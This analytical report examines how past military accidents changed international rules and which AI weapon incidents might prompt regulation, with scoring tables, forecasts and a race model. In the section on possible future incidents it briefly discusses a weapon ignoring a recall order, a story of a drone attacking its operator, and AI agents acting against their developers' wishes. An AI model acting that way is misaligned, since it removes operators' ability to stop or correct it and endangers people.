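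These studies help us judge AI that advises commanders. Maven already uses Claude, and a future version might recommend how to respond to an attack. If a model becomes much more aggressive under a deadline, officers should know that before they ask it for urgent advice. But the studies do not show what officers would do with the advice, or how often a real crisis would resemble the game.

They reveal almost nothing about how fielded weapons would interact. An automatic gun such as the Phalanx follows fixed rules and does not assess a rival's resolve. To find out whether two air defence networks could provoke each other, engineers would need to run both sets of software together thousands of times, with realistic sensor faults. Allies could do this with each other's systems. Tests between rivals' systems matter most but would be the hardest to run, because each side would have to guess at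 the other's software.

### Why governments might step back

Governments have strong reasons not to automate retaliation. If they did, a faulty sensor could start a war, and leaders would give up the chance to negotiate. Commanders who want more autonomous missile defenses may still want a person to decide whether to attack a foreign ship.

The historical record is also somewhat reassuring. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) says that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation. In most of those cases, though, weapons were slower and people had time to decide what to do next, as in the Cold War crises that led to new agreements. The record is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen with faster weapons.

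Some governments may find automation attractive despite the risk of accidents. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that the more a country fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike, the more autonomous systems will appeal to it. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to launch its missiles even if an attack had killed its leaders, although by most accounts a small crew still had to authorise the launch. Payne cites an experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggests that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. The same lack of control would also make it harder to stop a launch after a false alarm.

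Even with people formally in charge, software could make it harder to de-escalate. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, argues that decision aids will be destabilising because they replace human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. Some officers reportedly showed automation bias when using Maven, which is a reason to take his argument seriously. Still, people have also made poor decisions to go to war without such aids.

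A machine's error can also give leaders a way to avoid escalation. Without admitting to aggression, North's government could tell South that its frigate's software had misidentified a drone, offer compensation and switch the system to manual. South's leaders could accept an apology for a malfunction, which would be much easier to defend at home than forgiving a deliberate attack.

However, South would have to believe the explanation, and a government that had attacked on purpose could give the same one. North could make its account more credible by handing over the frigate's logs, but these would reveal how its air defences work. North would also have to decide quickly to share them with a rival that had just killed its sailors. This would be far more realistic if both sides had agreed beforehand on what each would disclose after an accident.

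### Promises to keep people in control

Governments have made clearer promises about human control of nuclear weapons than of other weapons. The United States, Britain and France stated in 2022 that they would keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle, and the White House included it in its written account of their meeting. These political statements are not treaties, and nobody inspects the software to check whether governments keep to them.

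No publicly known AI accident involving nuclear weapons preceded these promises. Governments can evidently respond to a danger from AI without a warning shot, at least when they give up little by doing so. These countries seem to have given up little, since none was known to be planning to let a computer launch its missiles.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi made a broader promise in Shenzhen in November 2026, agreeing that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but that phrase does not mention weapons.

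Without a text, it is unclear what the two presidents agreed to. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes Bessent's phrase "any military decisions". Taken literally, this would forbid a ship's crew from leaving its missile defences on automatic, which neither navy is likely to accept. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) describes the agreement as covering major military strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

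The difference matters because an accidental war would probably start with something small. A promise about major strikes would not cover the frigate shooting down a drone, and probably not the munitions that attacked its radar. It might first apply when the coastal battery fired its missiles, after six sailors had died.

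## Which past military accidents changed the rules?

Of the accidents compared here, the Lucky Dragon incident of 1954 did the most to change the rules, though it involved a single death at the time. Fallout from an American nuclear test sickened the crew of the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat. A mass movement against testing followed, and nine years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test only underground. The Soviet Union's destruction of a Korean airliner in 1983 also led to a new treaty rule. Two later shootdowns, of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and a Ukrainian one in 2020, killed a total of 466 people but changed much less. Many governments have also banned landmines and blinding lasers without any single accident prompting them to.

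### The Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Planners had expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, roughly 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents. The bomb went off on a coral reef, which greatly increased the fallout.

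*Atomic Tuna* (2026), an account in the history magazine Distillations, describes what happened to the 23 men on the Lucky Dragon, about 87 miles from the blast. They saw the western sky light up before dawn. Later a gritty dust fell on them for two hours, so thickly that they left footprints on the deck. Some tasted it, and some kept samples wrapped in paper. When they reached port two weeks later, their skin was blistered and their hair was falling out. In Osaka, the biophysicist Yasushi Nishiwaki ran a radiation meter over their tuna. A normal fish gave 20 or 30 counts a minute, but many of these gave up to 2,000 and one gave 60,000.

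The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, tried to play this down. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, suggested that caustic coral had burned the men and that their boat must have entered the official danger area, though it had been 14 miles outside. He also told officials privately that the boat might be a Soviet spy ship. But Japan had the crew, the boat and the ash, and its scientists could examine them without American help. Ukraine had the same advantage when it recovered the wreckage of Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia.

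The accident also affected people who had never been near Bikini, because they ate fish. According to Higuchi's *Political Fallout*, a history of the testing controversy, Japanese authorities checked tuna against a very strict limit to reassure people that it was safe, but they found more contaminated fish and set off a national panic. By the end of June the authorities had destroyed more than 400,000 pounds of tuna. In December they adopted a looser limit and stopped checking, and the market recovered.

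By then the protest had spread beyond concerns about tuna. Women in Tokyo had started a petition against nuclear weapons that eventually gathered 32 million signatures, according to the introduction to Wittner (2004), in *The Power of Protest*. That was more than a third of Japan's population. In September the boat's radioman, Aikichi Kuboyama, died of liver disease. Historians disagree about how certain it is that radiation contributed, but the New York Times called him the "world's first hydrogen-bomb casualty".

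Bravo also exposed people in the Marshall Islands to fallout. The United States, which administered the islands, evacuated 236 people, but only after leaving those on Rongelap and Utirik in the fallout for two days. In April 1954 islanders petitioned the United Nations to end the tests. Japan received $2 million in compensation in January 1955, but the islanders got nothing for their exposure until the mid-1960s. How badly people were hurt was a poor guide to how much attention they got, because the fishermen had a government that Washington needed as an ally, newspapers that reported on their health every day, and a public that remembered Hiroshima.

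### From one boat to a test ban

Despite the accident, the United States exploded five more bombs in the same series by mid-May. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on 2 April, but the US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium within the month, arguing that the country would lose its lead over the Soviet Union. *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), a government document, records that a member of the Atomic Energy Commission had proposed a moratorium on large tests on 5 February, more than three weeks before Bravo.

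Over the next few years, people found reasons to fear fallout beyond the Lucky Dragon. Nishiwaki gave his data to the physicist Joseph Rotblat in London, who worked out that the supposedly clean hydrogen bomb produced a lot of fallout. Rotblat's findings alarmed the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who issued a manifesto against nuclear weapons with Albert Einstein in 1955. In 1959, radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and parents in Minnesota now worried about contaminated food as shoppers in Osaka had.

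In late 1958 the three nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years. Public anger was an important reason. President Eisenhower said testing was "not evil" but complained that people had come to believe it was. The Soviet Union had also put pressure on him by announcing its own halt in March. That summer, experts from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect most violations of a ban (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

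This pause is the best evidence that fear of fallout could restrain governments even without a nuclear crisis. But the restraint was fragile. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, and the United States followed. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003).

### How much did the Cuban missile crisis matter?

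In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks the two countries were close to nuclear war. Nine months later they agreed on a test ban. An offer made shortly before the crisis helps separate the effect of the crisis from that of the Lucky Dragon accident.

On 27 August 1962, *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy and Macmillan, 1962) offered the Soviet Union either a ban on all tests, with inspections, or a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, without inspections. The Soviet delegate in Geneva rejected both that day and attacked the partial ban as an attempt to legalise underground tests, according to Reuters' *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals*. Yet the Soviet Union signed essentially the same partial ban on 5 August 1963. An accident that was already eight years old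 when the Soviet Union rejected the partial ban cannot explain why it accepted one eleven months later.

The Cuban Missile Crisis is an obvious candidate. As it ended on 28 October 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he wanted to continue talks on disarmament. Kennedy replied that the talks should give priority to the spread of nuclear weapons and a test ban, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on these messages. Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022) argues that the crisis made possible the test ban that non-nuclear states had sought since 1954.

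Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial nuclear test ban until late spring 1963. The Soviets and Americans spent the winter haggling over how many inspections a full ban would require. Khrushchev offered two or three a year, while the Americans had been asking for eight to ten and might have settled for five.

By summer Khrushchev had another motive, his worsening quarrel with China. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, cabled from Moscow on 18 July that Khrushchev hoped to isolate China as the only country refusing to cooperate, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. Harriman was guessing at Khrushchev's reasons, but the quarrel fits the timing better than Cuba alone does. Kennedy also hoped a ban would hold back China's nuclear programme.

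The protest movement was still involved after the crisis. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Norman Cousins, co-chair of the American antinuclear group SANE, carried messages between the two leaders and drafted part of the conciliatory speech that Kennedy gave in June. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that world opinion was the main reason for the treaty. Bundy was well placed to judge, though world opinion had not prevented the record year of testing in 1962.

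The Lucky Dragon accident was probably a large part of why governments were discussing a test ban in the 1950s, but it probably had little to do with their signing one in 1963. Hundreds of tests would have contaminated somebody's food sooner or later anyway, so the accident may only have made the movement start several years earlier. The Cuban crisis made both leaders more eager to agree, and China gave them a shared reason to do so in the summer of 1963.

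There is stronger evidence that the Cuban missile crisis led to the "hotline", a direct link between Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up. Urgent messages had taken hours to get through during the crisis. The hotline addressed that delay, cost little and required neither side to give up weapons.

### Why the ban was only partial

Underground testing let both governments end most fallout while continuing to develop weapons. Higuchi writes that American opponents of arms control had developed the technique for this purpose. Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support for the treaty by promising them an aggressive underground programme. In his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), he listed freedom from fallout as the second of four benefits, after reduced tension with the Soviet Union. He also admitted that the treaty would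 not reduce stockpiles or stop weapons production.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China went on testing in the open air for years. It also removed the most visible part of the arms race, which Kimball and Boese think weakened the pressure for a complete ban. *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of American attitudes after 1963, describes public involvement falling to a low level. Campaigners had hoped that fear of fallout would lead people to oppose nuclear weapons altogether, but for many Americans it seems to have led only to support for the treaty.

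### Korean Air Lines 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Alaska to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board, including a US congressman. The airliner's crew had apparently flown for hours with the autopilot in the wrong mode. Soviet officials first denied shooting the plane down and then called it a spy plane, but the United States played recordings of the fighter pilot's radio messages at the UN.

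Two weeks after the attack, President Reagan promised that civilian aircraft could use the GPS satellite navigation system for free once it was ready. GPS planners had already intended some civilian use, so the shootdown probably strengthened a commitment that would have come anyway. The following May, governments adopted Article 3 bis, an amendment to the main treaty on civil aviation that requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Enough of them had ratified it by 1998 for it to take effect.

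Washington could use a system it was already building to help prevent another disaster, while embarrassing its main rival. It therefore didn't need pressure from a popular movement to act.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missiles to track and attack many targets at once. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew had about seven minutes to identify the plane.

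The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* compares the ship's data tapes with what its sailors reported. *The Fog of War*, from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, explains some of the differences.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A civilian code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Flight path | Climbing steadily | Descending towards the ship |
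| Type of flight | Nothing that identified it as Iran Air 655 | Not a scheduled airliner |

The military signal was real, but it came from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and an operator attributed it to the plane taking off. The officer in charge of air defence accepted this because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both military and civilian signals. He had a sailor check the airline timetable, but the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones and the flight was 27 minutes late, so the sailor missed the listing.

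The mistaken belief that the plane was descending is harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from small numerical displays and compare the readings over time. Later analysts also point out that Aegis changed the airliner's track number when it merged data from several ships. The old number then went to another aircraft, which was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number could have received information about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

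Shortly before the Vincennes fired, the crew of USS Sides, a less advanced ship nearby, decided that the airliner was not hostile. The Vincennes crew made a worse judgement despite having better technology, although they were also in the middle of a gun battle.

The Navy's inquiry attributed the disaster mainly to sailors under stress. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that officers had feared for the reputation of Aegis, which largely escaped blame. The sailors also faced few consequences. A memorandum published with *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) approved the findings but ordered that an administrative censure be withdrawn.

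The inquiry rejected Iran's accusation that the United States had attacked the airliner deliberately. Washington expressed regret and in 1996 agreed to pay the victims' families about $62 million, without accepting legal liability. The Navy funded research on better displays and on how crews make decisions under stress. It kept Aegis in service, and several allies bought the system.

Article 3 bis, the rule against attacking airliners, was not yet in force in 1988, but it would not have stopped the crew, who thought they were firing at a fighter.

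### Ukraine International 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guard fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had launched missiles at American troops in Iraq. It was expecting retaliation but had left its airspace open to civilian flights. Iran denied responsibility for three days, then admitted it. Its investigators said an air defence crew had failed to realign its radar after moving, so the airliner appeared to be coming from a different direction. They said the crew fired without permission after failing to reach its commanders.

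Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, led an international effort to improve advice on flying near conflicts. An Iranian court later convicted ten members of the armed forces. No government accepted a binding duty to close its airspace when its own air defences are on alert. That simple precaution could have saved everyone on the flight, but closing airspace loses a government money and may reveal that it expects an attack.

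### Two bans without a single accident

In the mid-1990s, landmines killed or injured roughly 20,000 people a year, many of them farmers and children in countries whose wars had ended. No single explosion was unusual enough to change policy. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 and drew attention to the total with photographs, survivors' testimony and celebrity visits, most famously by Princess Diana.

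Governments first tried to deal with mines through the CCW, the consensus treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons, but they agreed only on tighter restrictions. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the CCW within about a year. By December 1997, 122 states had signed one, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they were leaving the mine ban treaty. It had lasted well, but became much less attractive to these countries once they no longer felt safe.

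Blinding lasers had injured far fewer people when governments banned them in October 1995. Sweden and the Red Cross had raised the problem in the 1980s, and by 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a laser that could damage eyesight at long range. The United States was working on lasers that could do similar harm, but changed its policy shortly before the final negotiations. The United States, Russia and China eventually joined the ban.

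Armies gave up very little under the ban on blinding lasers. It covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but allows lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. Armies were already buying large numbers of the permitted lasers and had few plans that depended on the banned ones. Officials could also easily imagine thousands of young veterans coming home blind.

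### What separates the cases

| Case | Main victims | Was the cause disputed? | Remedy available at the time | Did great powers gain? | Existing movement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky Dragon | Fishermen from an allied country | Briefly | Underground testing, a few years later | Yes, by 1963 | Small, then huge |
| Korean Air Lines 007 | Civilians, including Americans | Briefly | Treaty amendment, GPS | The United States did | No |
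| Iran Air 655 | Civilians from a hostile country | Iran alleged intent | Better displays and training | Little | No |
| Ukraine International 752 | Mostly Iranians and Canadians | For three days | Closing airspace | Little | No |
| Landmines | Civilians in poor countries | No | A complete ban | No | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | Mostly future soldiers | No | A narrow ban | Yes, at little cost | A small one |

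Six cases cannot establish which of these features matters most, and patterns are easy to find in hindsight. The cases suggest that the number of deaths matters less than one might expect. The Lucky Dragon incident killed one person but led to more change than Iran Air 655, which killed 290. Rules can also change without a movement, as when governments amended the aviation treaty within nine months of the Korean airliner disaster. The landmine case shows that a campaign can win a treaty despite opposition from great powers, but not that it can make them join.

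An undisputed cause seems to help change the rules but not to be enough on its own. Iran admitted that it had shot down the Ukrainian airliner, and nobody doubted that an American ship had shot down the Iranian airliner.

The clearest difference may be whether an accident exposed a deliberate practice or a mistake. Governments chose to test bombs in the open air and to lay mines, so they could agree to stop. The Soviet Union had intended to destroy an intruding aircraft, so a rule about how to treat intruders made sense. The crew of the Vincennes misread their screens and never meant to attack an airliner, and a treaty can't prevent such mistakes by forbidding them. Diplomats could have tried to restrict Aegis, the system that had helped to mislead the crew, but navies wanted it to protect their ships from missiles, and nothing else did that as well.

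## What kind of military incident would break the pattern?

The military incident most likely to change the rules on AI weapons is probably an automated air defence system shooting down an airliner. A recording of a weapon ignoring an order to stop would make people more afraid of AI in general, but it is less likely to happen.

### Six conditions

The weak reactions so far, and the older accidents that did change rules, suggest six things that would help an incident alarm people and lead them to act:

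1. Investigators can prove within days that a machine caused the harm. After Minab, people had settled on another explanation by the time they heard about Maven's role.
2. The audience identifies with the victims.
3. People can watch it happen. This condition has the least evidence behind it, because none of the known cases tests it well.
4. No individual can plausibly take the blame.
5. The same thing could happen at home. Fallout frightened people who had never been near a nuclear test because it reached their food.
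6. A remedy is ready, and governments can adopt it without giving up much.

Proving software's role in an incident may become harder as weapons change. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that investigators could reconstruct the logic of older automated systems after an accident, whereas trained software behaves unpredictably in conditions its training did not cover. But a flight log can prove that software chose a target even if nobody can explain why, and an unexplained choice might frighten people more than an explained one.

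### How the known incidents score

The table scores each incident 0 (no), 1 (partly) or 2 (yes) on each condition, for an audience in the United States and Europe. The proof scores depend on how long disclosure took, and the footage scores depend on what people have published. The other scores are judgments, and a reasonable person could change most of them by a point. The Patriot shootdowns did not involve AI but are useful for comparison.

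| Incident | Proof in days | Victims | Footage | No one to blame | Could happen at home | Remedy ready | Total (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Libya, 2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gaza (Lavender) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Test near Bakhmut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Minab | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Zaporizhzhia | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

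Gaza and Minab get 1 for footage because people saw the destruction but not what the software did. They get 0 for "no one to blame" because officers approved the strikes. Libya and Bakhmut score low mainly because the reported victims were fighters in distant wars and outsiders couldn't check what the drones had done.

Zaporizhzhia has the highest score, though only a middling one, and no poll shows that it alarmed the public. Either an incident needs a higher score to do that, or the list is incomplete. Russia had been killing Ukrainian civilians for years, so three more deaths may not have stood out. People who already blamed Russia for the war also had little reason to ask about the software.

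The armed forces clearly changed their procedures after the Patriot shootdowns and Minab, the two cases with the maximum score for having a remedy ready. This link is partly circular, because the best evidence that a remedy was ready is that somebody adopted it.

If the bomb takes the place of the machine, the Lucky Dragon accident would score about 10 for a Japanese audience, while Iran Air 655 would score 2 or 3 for an American one. These scores fit what happened, but the conditions are partly based on these two cases, so the fit is not an independent test.

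### Five incidents that could happen

We can use the same scale to rate incidents that have not happened yet. Every score here is a judgment, as is the estimated chance that the public learns of such an incident by 2035.

| Incident | Proof in days | Victims | Footage | No one to blame | Could happen at home | Remedy ready | Total (of 12) | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon kills its own country's soldiers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | High |
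| Automated air defence shoots down an airliner | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8 | Moderate |
| Drone swarm attacks civilians far from a war | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 | Moderate |
| Machines start a clash between nuclear powers | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Low |
| Recording shows a weapon ignoring a recall order | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Low |

An autonomous weapon killing its own side is the most likely of the five incidents, but it would be a weak warning. The army would hold the weapon and its logs, so it could find the cause within days, but it might not publish what it found. It could also switch off the faulty mode immediately, which would protect its soldiers but leave the public with little to demand. Most civilians would not expect the same thing to happen to them. Defenders of the weapon could also say that soldiers make such mistakes without any AI. The title of Ramos (2026),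 *We Shot the Wrong People*, is a reminder of this, although Ramos argues for human judgement over autonomous weapons.

An airliner would have passengers from many countries, and most people who saw the news would have flown themselves. Someone near the airport might film the missile. Wreckage would quickly identify the weapon, but only the battery's own records could show whether software or a person had decided to fire. The crew would be the obvious people to blame, as in 1988 and 2020. Simple remedies exist, such as requiring a person to approve every shot near civilian air routes, or closing the airspace. Remedies score only 1 because governments declined to make closures compulsory after Iran shot down the Ukrainian airliner.

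Air defence crews have shot down several airliners by mistake since 1988, and large drone attacks give armies a growing reason to leave their defences on automatic. That makes another such disaster fairly likely. But if the air defence system ran on fixed rules, the disaster would be a warning about automation rather than AI.

A swarm attack on a stadium or a market would cause enormous alarm, but mostly about terrorism rather than AI, because people would blame whoever launched the drones. The software on the Zaporizhzhia drone had learned to find propane tanks, and Staples (2026) warns in *The AI drone that killed on its own* that nothing stops the next one from learning to find people. Terrorists could buy the same cheap computer that ran it. Anti-drone defences could protect a stadium but not every street, so no remedy would be ready.

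A clash between nuclear powers could be the most frightening of the five, but proof that machines had started it might take years, because each side would have reasons to hide its logs and accuse the other. Leaders who had come close to nuclear war could still pursue reform without public proof, since they would know what had frightened them.

The strongest warning would be a log showing that a weapon received an order to stop and carried on. It would be hard to blame the person who gave the order, because they would have tried to prevent the harm. Colonel Hamilton's story of a drone that attacked its operator spread around the world even though no such test had happened.

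Such an incident is unlikely with the weapons known today. A drone that misses an order because of jamming has not ignored it, and the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently had no way to receive one. Simple recognition software also has no goal that a recall would frustrate, although a bug could still make a drone continue its attack after a recall. The risk would grow if armies put more capable models on their weapons, because OpenAI's agents have already done things that their developers tried to prevent. Even if an incident occurred, the public would see the recording only if the army released it or someone leaked it.

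### What forecasters expect

Of the five incidents, only the drone swarm has published forecasts close to it. There don't seem to be forecasts for the other four, though some forecasting questions cover part of what would have to happen.

| Question | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will an AI-driven event kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050? | May–June 2026 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
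| Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035? | November 2024 | 68% |
| Same question | October 2025 | 80% |
| Same question | 2026 | 75% |
| When will a G-20 country field fully autonomous lethal weapons? | August 2025 | Median May 2031 |
| Will armed conflict between the US and China kill at least 100 people before 2050? | October 2025 | 49% |

The 2050 figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Both the experts and the superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, thought that if such an event occurred, it had a 50% chance of happening by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. For the experts, that implies an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. They most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

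The Minab strike killed about 157 people less than three months before this survey began. If forecasters counted strikes like that one as AI-driven, they should have put the chance of another by 2050 close to 100%. Most probably had in mind an event for which AI was much more clearly responsible.

The "slaughterbots" question is on Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of events. The name comes from a 2017 film about small drones that hunt people. The 68% was the median of 53 forecasters who answered Wombat's question, *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035?* *What happens when war gets automated?*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gives the 75% figure and adds that a related forecast, on whether an autonomous assassination would occur by 2025, resolved as "no".

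Metaculus users gave a 75–80% chance to one kind of AI killing by 2035, which is hard to reconcile with the expert panel's answers, which imply about 31% for any AI-driven event of that size. One reason may be that the Metaculus question could count total deaths from several small attacks, while the panel considered a single event. The few dozen Metaculus forecasters also chose to answer a question about killer drones, so they may worry about them more than most people do.

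A third source, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), implies a higher risk still. It surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks each more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the risks were independent, these estimates would imply at least an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but it is still hard to reconcile with the other panel's estimate of 16% by 2031 for events that could be far less deadly.

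On Metaculus' 2025 question about when a G-20 country would field an autonomous weapon, the median forecast from 17 people was May 2031. Russia, a G-20 member, apparently flew such a weapon over Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The median forecast may therefore be nearly five years too late, unless "field" means regular use rather than testing.

The US–China figure, also from Metaculus (2025), covers fighting from any cause. If machines started one in ten such conflicts, which is a guess, the chance of a machine-started conflict would be about 5% before 2050 and lower by 2035.

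### What would governments do with the alarm?

Campaigners want a new treaty more than any other response, but it is one of the least likely to include the major military powers. In October 2025, 48 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign a treaty banning autonomous weapons before 2031, down from 11% in November 2024. They made that forecast before the deaths at Minab and Zaporizhzhia, but the Geneva conference in November 2026 gave little reason to raise it. Løvold points out that the conference's outcome still allows Russia and the United States to veto binding rules later. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

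Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* argues that a treaty ban is not the most tractable solution. The charity funds talks between American and Chinese experts, so it has a stake in that alternative, but the Geneva result supports its view.

Governments could adopt narrower rules more easily. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes basing oversight on how a system behaves rather than on what its makers intended. That would cover a drone that can hunt for targets by itself even if army rules call it semi-autonomous. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) calls for agreements that include authority to investigate incidents. Investigators with access to logs could make the next incident much easier to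 prove. After an airliner disaster, governments could also write such rules into aviation law instead of waiting for the weapons talks. They amended aviation law within nine months of the Korean shootdown.

When an autonomous weapon kills soldiers on its own side, the most likely response is for the army to pause its use of that weapon. Armies have done this before, and they can do it with an order rather than a treaty. Pausing is much harder during a war. If jamming stops most piloted drones, an army that grounds its autonomous ones may lose more soldiers in a month than the accident killed.

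Alarm over an incident could also lead governments to automate more. In September 2026, critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026). One remedy would be to attack fewer targets a day, but after Minab, Central Command chose to use more AI to check targets. A swarm attack would push governments the same way. If 100 drones arrived over two minutes, a person approving each defensive shot would have 1.2 seconds per drone. Police would therefore probably want guns that fire by themselves, and those guns could shoot down the wrong aircraft.

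A worse disaster would not guarantee a better response. On Metaculus (2024), 22 forecasters gave a 69% chance that governments would still do too little if AI killed more than a million people before 2050.

### Would an accident speed up the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the December 2025 model in which warning shots fail, gives a precise reason to expect little restraint. Two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence. It costs *I* to deploy, and the prize is worth *V*. The system is safe with probability π. If it is not, a catastrophe costs each country *D*. The loser gets a share *S* of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

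- Country that deploys first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Country that comes second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country prefers to go first once the first payoff exceeds the second. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is in both, so it cancels. What remains is a threshold for the prize:

V = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

Suppose two countries are competing to deploy a system that has an 80% chance of being safe. Deploying costs 10, a catastrophe would do 100 in damage to each country, and the winner takes the whole prize. Both countries will rush to deploy once the prize is worth 12.5. A country without a rival would wait until the prize was worth 37.5, when the expected gain would cover the deployment cost and the expected damage. If a warning shot convinced both countries that a catastrophe would do 500 in damage, the threshold for a country without a rival would rise to 137.5, but two rivals would still rush at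 12.5.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it covers only one thing that people might learn from an accident. They might also learn that the technology is less reliable than they thought. With the same formulas and invented numbers, different lessons move the threshold in different directions:

| What changes after the accident | Prize at which a country rushes to deploy |
|---|---|
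| Nothing | 12.5 |
| Both countries think a catastrophe would cost 500, not 100 | 12.5 |
| Both think their systems have a 40% chance of being safe, not 80% | 25 |
| A country thinks only its rival's system is less safe (75%) | 6.25 |
| A country thinks only its own system is less safe (75%) | 20 |
| The country that deploys an unsafe system loses an extra 50 | 25 |
| The loser gets a quarter of the prize | 25 |

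A higher threshold means a slower race. The paper emphasises the last two changes, liability and sharing the prize, and says that a warning shot will probably not be decisive unless it changes the payoffs. But by its formula, an accident that halves both countries' confidence in their systems slows the race as much as either of these examples. The effect might not last, because engineers would announce a fix and confidence would recover.

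Whose system failed also matters, because a country becomes more cautious after an accident with its own system but more eager to deploy its own first after an accident with a rival's.

The paper suggests that its result may extend to autonomous weapons, but two of its assumptions fit them badly. One is that a failure harms both countries equally. A weapon that kills its own army's soldiers harms only the country that deployed it, much like the liability in the table. Friendly fire should therefore slow an army down even without a new law, which fits what American commanders did with the Patriot.

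The formula's other assumption is that the winner takes everything. An army can copy a rival's drone within months, so coming second does not mean losing everything. As the loser's share of the prize approaches half, the formula's threshold rises without limit and neither country has a reason to go first. Yet Russia and Ukraine are both hurrying, because a better drone can save their own soldiers this month, whatever the other side builds later. Their race does not depend on a single final prize, so sharing the prize would not stop it.

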